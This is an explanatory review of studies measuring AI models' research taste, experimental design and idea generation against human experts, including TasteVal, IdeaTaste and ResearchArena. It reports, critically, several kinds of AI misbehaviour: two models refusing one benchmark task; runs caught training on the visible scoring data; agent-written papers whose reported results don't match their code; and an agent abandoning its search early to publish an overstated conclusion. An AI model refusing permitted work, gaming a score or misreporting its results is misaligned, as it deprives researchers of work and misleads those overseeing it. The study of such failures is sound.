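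ICLR's reviewers had seen the full papers, so disappointing results may have lowered their scores for sound experiments. To check this, the team asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound.

In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave eight models the aims and findings of 19 recent papers and asked which of two directions each project should take next, one from the paper itself and one from a similar paper. Across 80 pairs, the models chose the authors' direction regardless of which option came first 45.0–67.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random answers. A rule that picked the option closest in meaning to the rest of the paper would have scored 80%, so agreeing with the authors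 doesn't require much judgement. Nor does disagreeing prove bad judgement, since Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' direction as the correct answer, and several models often preferred the same alternative.

Research taste can also be tested against papers' reputations, which requires no panel of experts. Baig and colleagues list TastyBench among the earlier attempts to measure taste by how quickly papers collect citations. Trehan and Chopra object that citations reflect the authors' visibility and the venue's prestige more than the quality of the research. A model could do well on such a test by recognizing fashionable topics. Citations also accumulate slowly, so by the time a paper has enough of them, newer models may have been trained on text that discusses it.

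### Choosing among ten ideas

Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas and enough compute to try one, and it asks a model to choose by a knockout tournament. The model compares two ideas at a time and the winner goes on to the next round. Six of the ten ideas skip the first round, so the best idea has to win three comparisons if it is one of those six and four if it isn't. If the model is right 60% of the time, the chance that the best idea wins the tournament is:

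(6/10) × 0.6³ + (4/10) × 0.6⁴ = 0.18

Choosing at random would find the best idea 10% of the time. The model nearly doubles the laboratory's chances, but it still misses the best idea more than 80% of the time.

| Accuracy on pairs | Chance of choosing the best of ten | Chance of choosing the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 18% | 5% |
| 77% | 41% | 1% |
| 90% | 70% | below 0.1% |

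The value of such predictions depends on how much the ideas differ in quality. If the ten are almost equally good, missing the best one matters little. If one is worth more than all the others together, as the interviewee who expected a power law would predict, an 82% chance of missing it is a serious drawback. Even so, avoiding the worst ideas is useful when each attempt takes weeks of computing.

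The calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to be wrong about any pair. Ren and colleagues found a different pattern when they varied the number of options. Their models behaved roughly as if they knew the answer to some questions and guessed on the rest:

accuracy = a + (1 − a)/k

Here k is the number of options and a is the share of questions the model can answer correctly without guessing. If a model is 76% accurate with three options, a is 0.64, and its accuracy with ten options would still be about 68%. Such a model does much better on long lists than the tournament suggests, but only on the kind of question it can answer without guessing.

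### Why do the results conflict?

A model may score well on published work because it has memorized the results, even if it can't judge new ideas. Wen and colleagues guarded against this with their cut-off date. Mule and colleagues' main test offers less protection because its training and test ideas come from the same years, and Qwen3's original training data may have covered many of them. The model scored only about 25% before fine-tuning, so it couldn't simply look up the answers, but fine-tuning may have taught it to use results it had partly memorized. Memory can't explain the 76% score on Ren and colleagues' questions, although those experiments were tiny and artificial.

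Some pairs are also easier than they appear. Authors usually report that their new method beats older ones, so a model could do well by always choosing the newer method. That rule would be useless for choosing among ideas that are all new. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their system did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't make the system more likely to choose them, though it chose longer descriptions slightly more often. Their pairs still leave out most ideas that researchers tried, abandoned and never wrote up, which are the ones a laboratory would most like to avoid.

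The best-supported finding is that a model trained on past results can pick the better of two published methods far more often than chance. This finding is based on measured outcomes and more than a thousand checked pairs, and two teams reached it with different models and data. The evidence that such a model beats experts is much weaker because it comes from 45 pairs. The evidence that it can choose among new ideas is weaker still. It consists mainly of 33 pairs and a set of rankings that hardly improved on the order in which the models wrote down their ideas.

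Errors in the answer key pull scores towards 50%, which partly explains why models look so much worse on *TASTE*. Suppose the key is wrong for one pair in five. A perfect judge would score 80%, and a judge who is right about two-thirds of the pairs would score 60%. Measured outcomes can be noisy too. In one of Kanke's examples, models ran four versions of the same test and every result supported the hypothesis, but one counted as a failure because its threshold was a difference of 8 percentage points instead of 5.

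The tests also reward different things, because an idea can be likely to work and still not be worth trying. In Kanke's study, the models' first choices passed their thresholds 47% of the time and their last choices 29%, so the rankings favoured experiments that were more likely to succeed. But when models judged one another's lists, they put obvious follow-ups near the top and chose a paper's less obvious extensions less often than chance. The human disagreements in *TASTE* divide similarly, with about 23% coming from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. Training on past results could improve a model's expectations about the facts, but those results don't show how much a discovery would matter. A laboratory that relied on such a model might therefore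 run more successful experiments but miss an unusual idea that would have changed its next training run.

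## Can AI systems design experiments as well as human experts?

In most of those tests, a model judges an idea from its description. A working researcher also sees results and can change her plan, so a poor first guess matters less if she corrects it quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill in *TasteVal* by giving models and human experts the same research problems and the same amount of computing. They call this skill experimental taste, meaning the part of research taste other than choosing the problem.

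### Separating the planner from the coder

TasteVal has eight tasks, which include selecting pretraining data, training language models, predicting human preferences and making a model resist hostile prompts. In each run, a person or a model acts as the Researcher, who describes experiments and interprets the results but never writes code. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, which runs each experiment on a single H100 chip and reports what happened, without conclusions or advice. Because every Researcher directs the same Coder, a better score should come from better research decisions rather than better programming.

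A run ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours of real time, whichever comes first. Thinking does not count toward the 40 hours. The Researcher can see how each attempt scores on one set of data, but the final score comes from a second, hidden set. This penalizes a Researcher who keeps a change that only happened to suit the visible data.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that future models can't train on them, but they published one they had left out of the benchmark. In it, the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss, with each language weighted equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. If each language got an equal share, about 55 million tokens, the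 model would have to train on all the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher must decide whether that much repetition helps, and whether to filter out spam and cookie notices when filtering leaves even less Zulu. The Coder may not make such choices, and a separate AI monitor rejects any description too vague to implement without them.

The 24 experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant literature before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The baseline is therefore higher than an average expert's result would be, while each model's result is an average over six runs per task.

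The rules also put the experts at a disadvantage. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which many researchers at AI companies now do every day. The monitor rejected about 12% of their proposals, mostly for leaving out details, compared with 2% of those from Claude Opus 5.5. Rejected proposals used no chip time, so the rejections probably frustrated the experts more than they lowered their scores.

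### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure experimental taste as a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = compute the expert baseline needs for a given score / compute the model needs for the same score

If the best expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model does worse, finishing its 40 hours with a score the expert reached after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The comparison always uses the final score of whichever run did worse, because both runs reached it.

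A multiplier of 2 means half the time on the same chip. It doesn't mean that half as many chips would be enough, because each experiment builds on the results of earlier ones.

The simple ratio works poorly for models far from human level. It can't rank models that never reach the expert's first score, and it doesn't measure how far a model gets beyond the expert's last score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with the closest of three references (GPT-4, the experts and Claude Opus 5.0) and use that reference to convert the result into expert units.

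They also calculate a performance multiplier, which depends only on the final result, regardless of compute. A deliberately weak solution counts as 0 and the best expert's final score as 1, so a model that scores halfway between them has a multiplier of 0.5.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
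| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human expert | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Four models have a central estimate above the experts, but in their standard form only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude from one task to another. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also refused to do one of the eight tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn scored everyone on the other seven, Opus 5.5 still got 2.25. The best model therefore probably beats the best of two or more experts on problems like these, but its lead could be anywhere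 from 15% to more than fourfold.

### What the cost difference means

A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and a run by an expert cost $9,123, about 32 times as much. Both figures include the Coder, the monitors and the chip. The experts' figure also includes pay of $119 an hour, and the median expert worked for 67 hours.

This difference would matter much less in a leading laboratory. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, 40 hours of chip time cost $100, so nearly all the saving comes from the expert's pay. If the same project needed $1 million of experiments, replacing the expert would cut the total bill by less than 1%, while halving the compute would save $500,000. The compute multiplier is therefore a better guide than the price to what such a model would be worth at the frontier, provided the multiplier stays the same at that scale.

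The low price suggests that the models could do better. A laboratory could start about 30 runs of Opus 5.5 for the cost of one expert and keep the best. Jaffe and Sherburn also say they put limited effort into tuning the agents.

### Has experimental taste improved faster?

The compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months from 2023 until December 2025 and has since doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7–5.0). A statistical test dates the change to 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis with different references, tasks and models, and the typical doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. The evidence that the pace changed is slightly weaker. The change appeared in at least 91% of simulated datasets under nearly every variation, but in 82% when they left out the two newest models.

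The final scores don't show the same change. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (95% interval 8.4–29.8), with no statistically significant break.

The two trends can differ because research gets harder as a project goes on. An expert might progress quickly in the first few hours and slowly after that. The table uses invented numbers for such a case to show which multiplier a model would get for each final score.

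| Model's score after 40 hours | When the expert reached that score | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 hour | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 2 hours | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 10 hours | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 20 hours | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 40 hours | 1 |

Raising the final score from 0.2 to 0.5 doubles the compute multiplier, while raising it from 0.8 to 1.0 quadruples it. A model whose score improved at a steady pace would therefore appear to accelerate, measured by the multiplier, as it approached the expert's level.

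The real results fit this explanation, since the same gain in score now corresponds to a much larger gain in the compute multiplier. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the final score grew by a factor of 3.2 and the compute multiplier by a factor of 9. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the final score grew by a factor of only 1.6, but the compute multiplier grew by a factor of 8.

So the three-month doubling is poor evidence that models suddenly began to learn research skills faster. It may still be the right number for a laboratory short of chips, which cares how many hours of computing it saves. The final scores don't rule out a real acceleration, because their most likely break falls on the same day in December and the test has little power with so few models.

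Newer models also keep making progress for longer. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their solution after the first 30 hours of chip time, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 often kept the first solution that worked and spent the remaining hours adjusting its settings. Some of the recent gain may therefore come from persistence, which matters more on a 40-hour project than on a short one.

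### Does the separate Coder hold models back?

Separating planning from coding might handicap a model that could learn from its own code and logs. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having Opus 4.8 do both jobs on all eight tasks. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it planned for a separate Coder, so the separation made no measurable difference. Working alone cost about half as much. The single agent did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often, and it was slightly more likely to pursue improvements that were due to chance.

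Cheating doesn't explain the results either. An AI auditor checked every run for scores obtained in forbidden ways, and the researchers checked its flags by hand. The most common violation was training on the visible scoring data. The auditor flagged none of the final solutions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0.

### When nobody supplies the score

Researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress. A team that wants a model to give better medical advice, for example, has no number that measures "better". To imitate this situation, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of the tasks so that the Researcher no longer saw the scoring method, the scores or the data behind them.

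On those four tasks, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both fell by more than half, but with only four tasks neither fall is statistically significant. The experts never attempted the harder versions and might have lost as much efficiency on them, so these figures are a lower limit on the models' performance relative to people.

Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, which often predicted the hidden score badly. The newer model therefore seems better at working out what a vague goal requires, which is harder than improving a visible score. But the two multipliers fell by a similar proportion, so the experiment provides no evidence that models are catching up faster or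 slower on problems without a clear score.

### Thinking instead of running experiments

More thinking raised Opus 5.0's compute multiplier from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.97 at the middle one and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then changed the software so that, while an experiment ran, the model had to keep working until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. On the six tasks in this comparison, the changed version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version at the highest setting and cost 53% more. The interval for that efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the change may not have helped.

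With the extra time, the model often wrote down the result it expected and decided in advance what would make it stop an experiment. It also searched the literature much more widely. If the gain is real, it is small-scale evidence that extra AI labour can replace some experiment compute, something the studies of company spending couldn't establish. But the extra thinking also runs on chips, so a laboratory would save compute overall only if its experiments used enough of it.

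### Noise and prediction

The models were worse than the best experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. If identical runs differ by 0.02, a gain of 0.01 may be luck, and a Researcher who accepts several such gains builds later experiments on changes that do nothing.

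The experts also worked in smaller steps. They usually changed one thing at a time and proposed about 49 experiments per run, while Opus 5.5 proposed about 24. Fable 5.1 tended to put several training runs in one experiment and rarely cancelled an experiment unless the code was faulty, whereas the experts cancelled about five experiments per run. All the experts asked about the Coder's progress, typically 28 times per run, while almost a third of the model runs included no such question. This close supervision didn't save the experts enough compute to beat Opus 5.5. But a model that combined its own strengths with the experts' caution about noise would probably do even better.

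A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. To measure this skill, Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 finished experiments from four of the tasks. They gave models a description of each experiment, along with the earlier experiments from the same run and their scores, and asked them to predict its score. They divided each prediction's error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that run. If scores had been changing by 0.10 on average, a prediction that was off by 0.04 would count as an error of 0.4.

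Guessing that nothing would change gave an error of 0.608, and guessing the best score so far gave 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because repeating the same experiment gives different scores. The best models have closed about half of the gap between the simplest guess and that limit. The error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and at that pace models wouldn't close 90% of the gap until about October 2030. Models have overtaken the experts but still make large errors when predicting the results of their own experiments. They can recover from a wrong prediction when each result arrives within hours, but they would have more trouble if a single run took a month.

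### Objections to the tasks

The most serious objection is that the tasks are much smaller and tidier than frontier research. Each uses one chip, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and gives nearly the same result every time. Jaffe and Sherburn accept that this may make the models look better than they are. They rated their tasks an average of 7.5 on METR's 16-point messiness scale, compared with about 3.7 for an earlier set of METR's tasks. They note that these are their own ratings and that the kinds of messiness their tasks lack are among the most important in real research.

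Scale may matter even more than tidiness. The mistaken rule that Chinchilla scaling replaced came partly from testing on small models. The hardest judgement in work on large models is whether a result from a small model will hold in one thousands of times larger. A Researcher in TasteVal never has to predict results beyond the scale one chip can reach in 40 hours, so the benchmark can't show whether models have this skill.

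Large laboratories also run many experiments at once, while TasteVal allows one at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn think models are probably improving faster at parallel research, in which case the doubling time would be shorter than three months. This is plausible, since a model can read a hundred reports much faster than a person can, but they didn't test it.

TasteVal also doesn't measure whether a model can choose a good problem. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that if this skill improves more slowly than experimental design, forecasts based on their results are upper limits. A political science study suggests that it does lag behind. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading scholar in the field. The newest models designed better studies than he had but mostly failed to pick better questions. One scholar's work is a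 narrow standard, and the results may not carry over to machine learning, but the split resembles the way Anthropic's staff divide work with Claude. Hall and Myers also describe TasteVal as evidence about AI's ability to direct its own research, which goes too far because people chose every problem in it.

Zvi Mowshowitz titled a section of *AI #189*, an October issue of his newsletter, "AIs are good at the type of research taste we can measure." A commenter in the online discussion of Baig and colleagues' benchmark argues that this limit on measurement may become a bigger problem, because developers will probably train models to do well on such tests. Models should then get much better at research with checkable results, but nobody knows how much of that skill will carry over to research whose results are hard to check. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly argue that progress could speed up, since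 laboratories may not have started training directly for experimental taste. Both arguments could be right, so scores could rise faster than before while becoming a worse guide to research that has no score.

There are other reasons for caution about the trend. The gains have come mostly from better tuning and adaptation, and none of the submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn labelled contained a component new to the literature. Outsiders can't check how realistic the tasks are, because the tasks are kept secret to protect them. Three members of the project behind the AI Futures Model, a forecast in which improving taste can drive a rapid acceleration, supported the design of the benchmark. That explains why the results come in a unit that forecasters can use. Their involvement doesn't make the measurements wrong, but a repeat by a group with no forecast of its own would be valuable.

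### Choosing the next step in real projects

Anthropic tested a narrower skill, choosing the next step in an investigation, on real work that had no ready-made score. From sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, it picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before the session got back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

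Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, beat it 64% of the time. Because there were only 129 cases, each figure could be off by eight or nine points in either direction, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so neither figure means that the model has better judgement than the researcher. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of those. Suppose all decisions resembled one of these two sets. A model that won 64% of the weak moments and 20% of the strong ones would win half of all decisions if about a third of the researcher's moves were strong. If researchers make strong moves more often than that, they are still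 ahead overall.

A model could be useful without being better than human experts at designing experiments. A researcher who could tell when she was unsure could ask it for a suggestion then and otherwise keep her own plan. But Anthropic identified the bad moments after the sessions had ended, and nobody has shown that researchers or models can recognize them as they happen.

The low score on the strong moments shows that the judge didn't simply prefer whatever a Claude model wrote. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge knew that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but could assess the model's step only by how promising it looked, so a reasonable suggestion might have won even if it would have failed an hour later. Restarting some of these sessions from the same point and following the model's advice would show how often that happens.

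## Can AI systems come up with new research ideas?

People chose every problem in TasteVal, and in most tests of judgement the models only compare ideas that somebody else has written down. To do without human ideas, a laboratory would need models that produce good ones. That ability is harder to test than judgement, because an answer key can't include ideas that nobody has had yet.

### AI ideas before and after anyone tried them

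In 2024, AI ideas seemed to be ahead of human ones. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 NLP researchers to write one idea each for a new way of prompting language models, on topics such as bias, factuality and mathematics. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied an idea on the same topic for each human one. It searched for related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, dropped near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style so that reviewers couldn't recognize the AI ideas by their prose.

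Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing where they came from. On a ten-point scale, they gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

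The human ideas were not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. Their overall scores closely followed how exciting an idea seemed and were almost unrelated to how feasible it was.

A follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the ratings held up once the ideas were carried out. It had 43 researchers execute 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas, assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details of the experiments but had to keep the proposed method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code, again without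 knowing whether each idea came from a human or an AI.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores on all four, but those final differences are not significant if each idea counts as one data point. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't prove that the human ideas were better.

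Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed that the method would work, and the experiments then showed whether it did. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", did little better than a basic prompt for empathy. AI proposals also included studies that were hard to carry out. Six called for people to evaluate the model's answers, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed that change. Leaving out the six didn't alter the result, so most of the loss must have other causes.

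Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out before the first reasoning models, and AI agents can now do much of the coding that filled those 103 hours. Prompting is also a narrow field in which anyone can test an idea with few resources. Still, the follow-up is a good reason to distrust high ratings of untested ideas, including newer models' ideas.

### Do AI proposals anticipate later research?

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) judged AI-written research proposals against the research that people went on to publish. Agents built on six language models searched a collection of papers published up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The collection covered four fields: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Zhong and colleagues then compared the proposals with papers from the same fields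 published between January and August 2026.

The first comparison measures how much the citations of a proposal and a published paper overlap. It divides the number of sources they share by the number of different sources they cite in total. If a proposal cites 20 papers, a published paper cites 30 and they share 10, the overlap is 10/40 = 0.25. For each document, only the overlap with its closest match in the other group counts.

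The second comparison covers ideas. A language model summarizes each document in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then judges which parts of a published paper also appear in any of the most similar proposals. Rare matches count for more:

weight of a part = −log₂(share of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper on that part)

Among the 2026 papers on machine learning systems, 28% shared a problem with another paper, while only 4% shared an approach. Because shared approaches are rarer, matching an approach gets a weight of 4.6, about two and a half times the weight of 1.8 for matching a problem.

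Even the published papers were not very similar by this measure, scoring 11–14% when compared with one another. The AI proposals averaged 18% of that level, or roughly 2% in absolute terms, and 26% of the human level on citations. No set of proposals reached half the human level on either measure.

The models found the right problem much more often than the right approach. For example, a mixture-of-experts model loses time whenever it has to fetch one of its parts from outside fast memory. A 2026 paper addressed this by training the model's router, the component that picks the parts for each input, to favour parts it had used recently. One proposal from Qwen3.8-27B was instead to leave the model unchanged, predict which parts it would need, and fetch them in advance. Another Qwen proposal did suggest training the router, so Qwen could come up with the published idea but didn't do so reliably.

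Writing more proposals helped little. Zhong and colleagues had two of the models write up to 17 times the original number, enough to match the number of published papers, but the scores levelled off well below the human level.

Repetition is part of the reason. The agent from 2024 wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct. Zhong and colleagues found that agents still repeat themselves when they choose their own topics, but much less when each is assigned one. Their diversity score measures how little a proposal shares with similar ones. In machine learning systems, assigning topics raised this score from 49% to 83% for K2 Horizon, close to the 85% for published papers. The model's score for matching published ideas rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. Assigning topics is therefore enough to get a wide variety of ideas from some models, but it does little to steer them towards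 what researchers will choose.

### Is matching the community a fair test of originality?

Matching rewards a model for predicting what other people will do, so an original idea may score poorly. A proposal for the transformer written a few years early would probably have matched very few of the following year's papers. The published papers also have an unfair advantage, because researchers in 2026 could respond to the same new work, while the agents could search only papers published by the end of 2025. Four of the six models may have seen papers from 2026 in training, but they matched fewer published ideas than the two older models.

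The models' results suggest that matching human ideas is a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from human reviewers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the worst at matching but got the highest ratings of any model. A vague proposal may match more papers because it fits more of them.

Zhong and colleagues ran a blind review in which eleven researchers assessed 96 proposals and 96 published papers. Half of the items in each group had a match in the other. If the unmatched proposals were good ideas that researchers had overlooked, they should have scored at least as well as the matched ones.

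| Score out of 100 | Matched papers | Matched proposals | Unmatched papers | Unmatched proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 50.0 | 39.2 | 49.0 | 37.9 |
| Contribution | 53.5 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 45.1 |
| Feasibility | 74.5 | 66.2 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 69.0 | 54.2 | 72.4 | 46.6 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than missed opportunities. The reviewers' scores only partly support this. Reviewers rated the unmatched proposals less likely to succeed than the matched ones, but almost equal in contribution and overall quality. With 48 proposals in each group, some of the difference in expected success may be due to chance. The review provides no evidence of a large supply of overlooked good ideas, but it can't rule out a few excellent ones, which might be all a laboratory needs.

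The wider gap between proposals and papers is better established, though it has other possible causes. Researchers had already run the experiments for the published papers and could leave out whatever failed. Reviewers also guessed that a document was AI-generated in 86% of reviews of proposals and 39% of reviews of papers, so the review was only partly blind. Ratings of expected success are also forecasts, and such forecasts proved unreliable when researchers tried the ideas from 2024.

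DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals even scored higher than the published papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, though this result is based on only 16 proposals. The six models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but no flagship model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The low matching scores are therefore better evidence about cheaper models than about the best ones.

### Did anyone invent anything in TasteVal?

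The strongest models did take part in TasteVal, where the researchers could see what the ideas achieved. Jaffe and Sherburn chose 540 final solutions, 30 from each of 18 models, and had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort them into four levels of novelty. A tuned solution follows a known recipe with adjusted settings. A composed one combines known components in a way nobody has published. A modified one changes the structure of at least one component, and an invented one contains a component new to the literature.

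None of the 540 solutions counted as invented. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs, in case the models had tried something new and dropped it, and found no inventions there either.

The human experts also invented nothing, so the result isn't evidence that people are more inventive than models. Of their solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The tasks may not reward invention. A researcher with one chip and 40 hours of computing can usually gain more from combining known methods than from trying a risky new one. In the NanoGPT speedrun, too, inventions became common only after people had used up the ready-made improvements.

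The human sample is also small. If experts invented something in one project out of ten, 24 projects would contain no invention about 8% of the time. The 540 AI solutions are stronger evidence that models rarely invent anything on tasks like these, although one model's runs on the same task tend to be similar, so they aren't fully independent.

Recent models depart somewhat more from known methods. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model produced more than one modified solution out of 30. Most runs with at least half the experts' efficiency produced composed solutions, while less efficient runs mostly tuned known recipes. Combining existing methods well therefore seems to be enough to match experts on a well-defined task. But someone else must first invent those methods, so a laboratory that relied on such models would still need a source of new ones.

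### Can agents carry out a whole project?

An agent that does a whole project has to choose an approach, test it and recognize when to give up. The best-known early success came from The AI Scientist, a system made by the Japanese company Sakana AI. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that Sakana submitted three papers by the system's second version for blind review at an ICLR workshop in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

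One success in three shows that an agent can produce a paper that passes a workshop's review, but reviewers' decisions are inconsistent. NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and publicize only the ones that get in.

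*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ResearchArena, in which three coding agents chose ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers in 13 areas of computer science. Each agent made three attempts per area, all of which were reported, producing 117 papers at about $9 each.

An AI reviewer that saw only the papers gave the ones written by Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, an average score of 5.45 out of 10. The average human submission to ICLR would have scored 5.42. But the same reviewer barely distinguished good human papers from bad ones. It scored accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher.

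When Zhang and colleagues let AI reviewers inspect the code and results as well, Claude Code's average score fell to 4.60. The researchers then checked everything by hand and concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference, mainly because of the quality of the experiments.

| Share of papers with the problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported results or settings don't match the code or output | 31% | 5% | 77% |
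| Too few or too narrow experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments differ from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Faster hardware didn't help. In the eight areas that need graphics processors, Codex repeated its projects on Nvidia H100 chips instead of slower ones, and its average score fell slightly. The agents' experiments were poor even when computing wasn't scarce, although these tests used models from early 2026 and very small budgets. Zhang and colleagues focused their own checks on honesty and rigour because novelty is subjective. Their verdict is therefore better evidence of how well the agents carried out their ideas than of how original the ideas were.

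### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents much larger budgets and tougher reviewers. They took the main research question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, let an agent work on it for six days, and had one of the original paper's authors grade the result. They call this a shadow evaluation. Because the submissions are unpublished, the agent can't find the answer online, and the reviewer has already spent months on the question.

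One question was about the personas, or characters, that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data receives data unlike the data it was trained on. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for model use, plus money for chips. Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main problems began after disappointing first results, not with their initial ideas. Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. Originality scored 3 out of 4 for one paper and 2 for the other, and no aspect of either paper scored higher than its originality. The agents also did all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments.

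The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches to finding a detector and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small tests on artificial data. It had 110 hours left, but instead of resuming the search, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

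This is a failure of research taste, because the agents drew a strong conclusion from weak tests and abandoned their best ideas too soon. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, and the agents' own review tool did not recommend acceptance in any of about 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and they left more than half of their model budget unspent.

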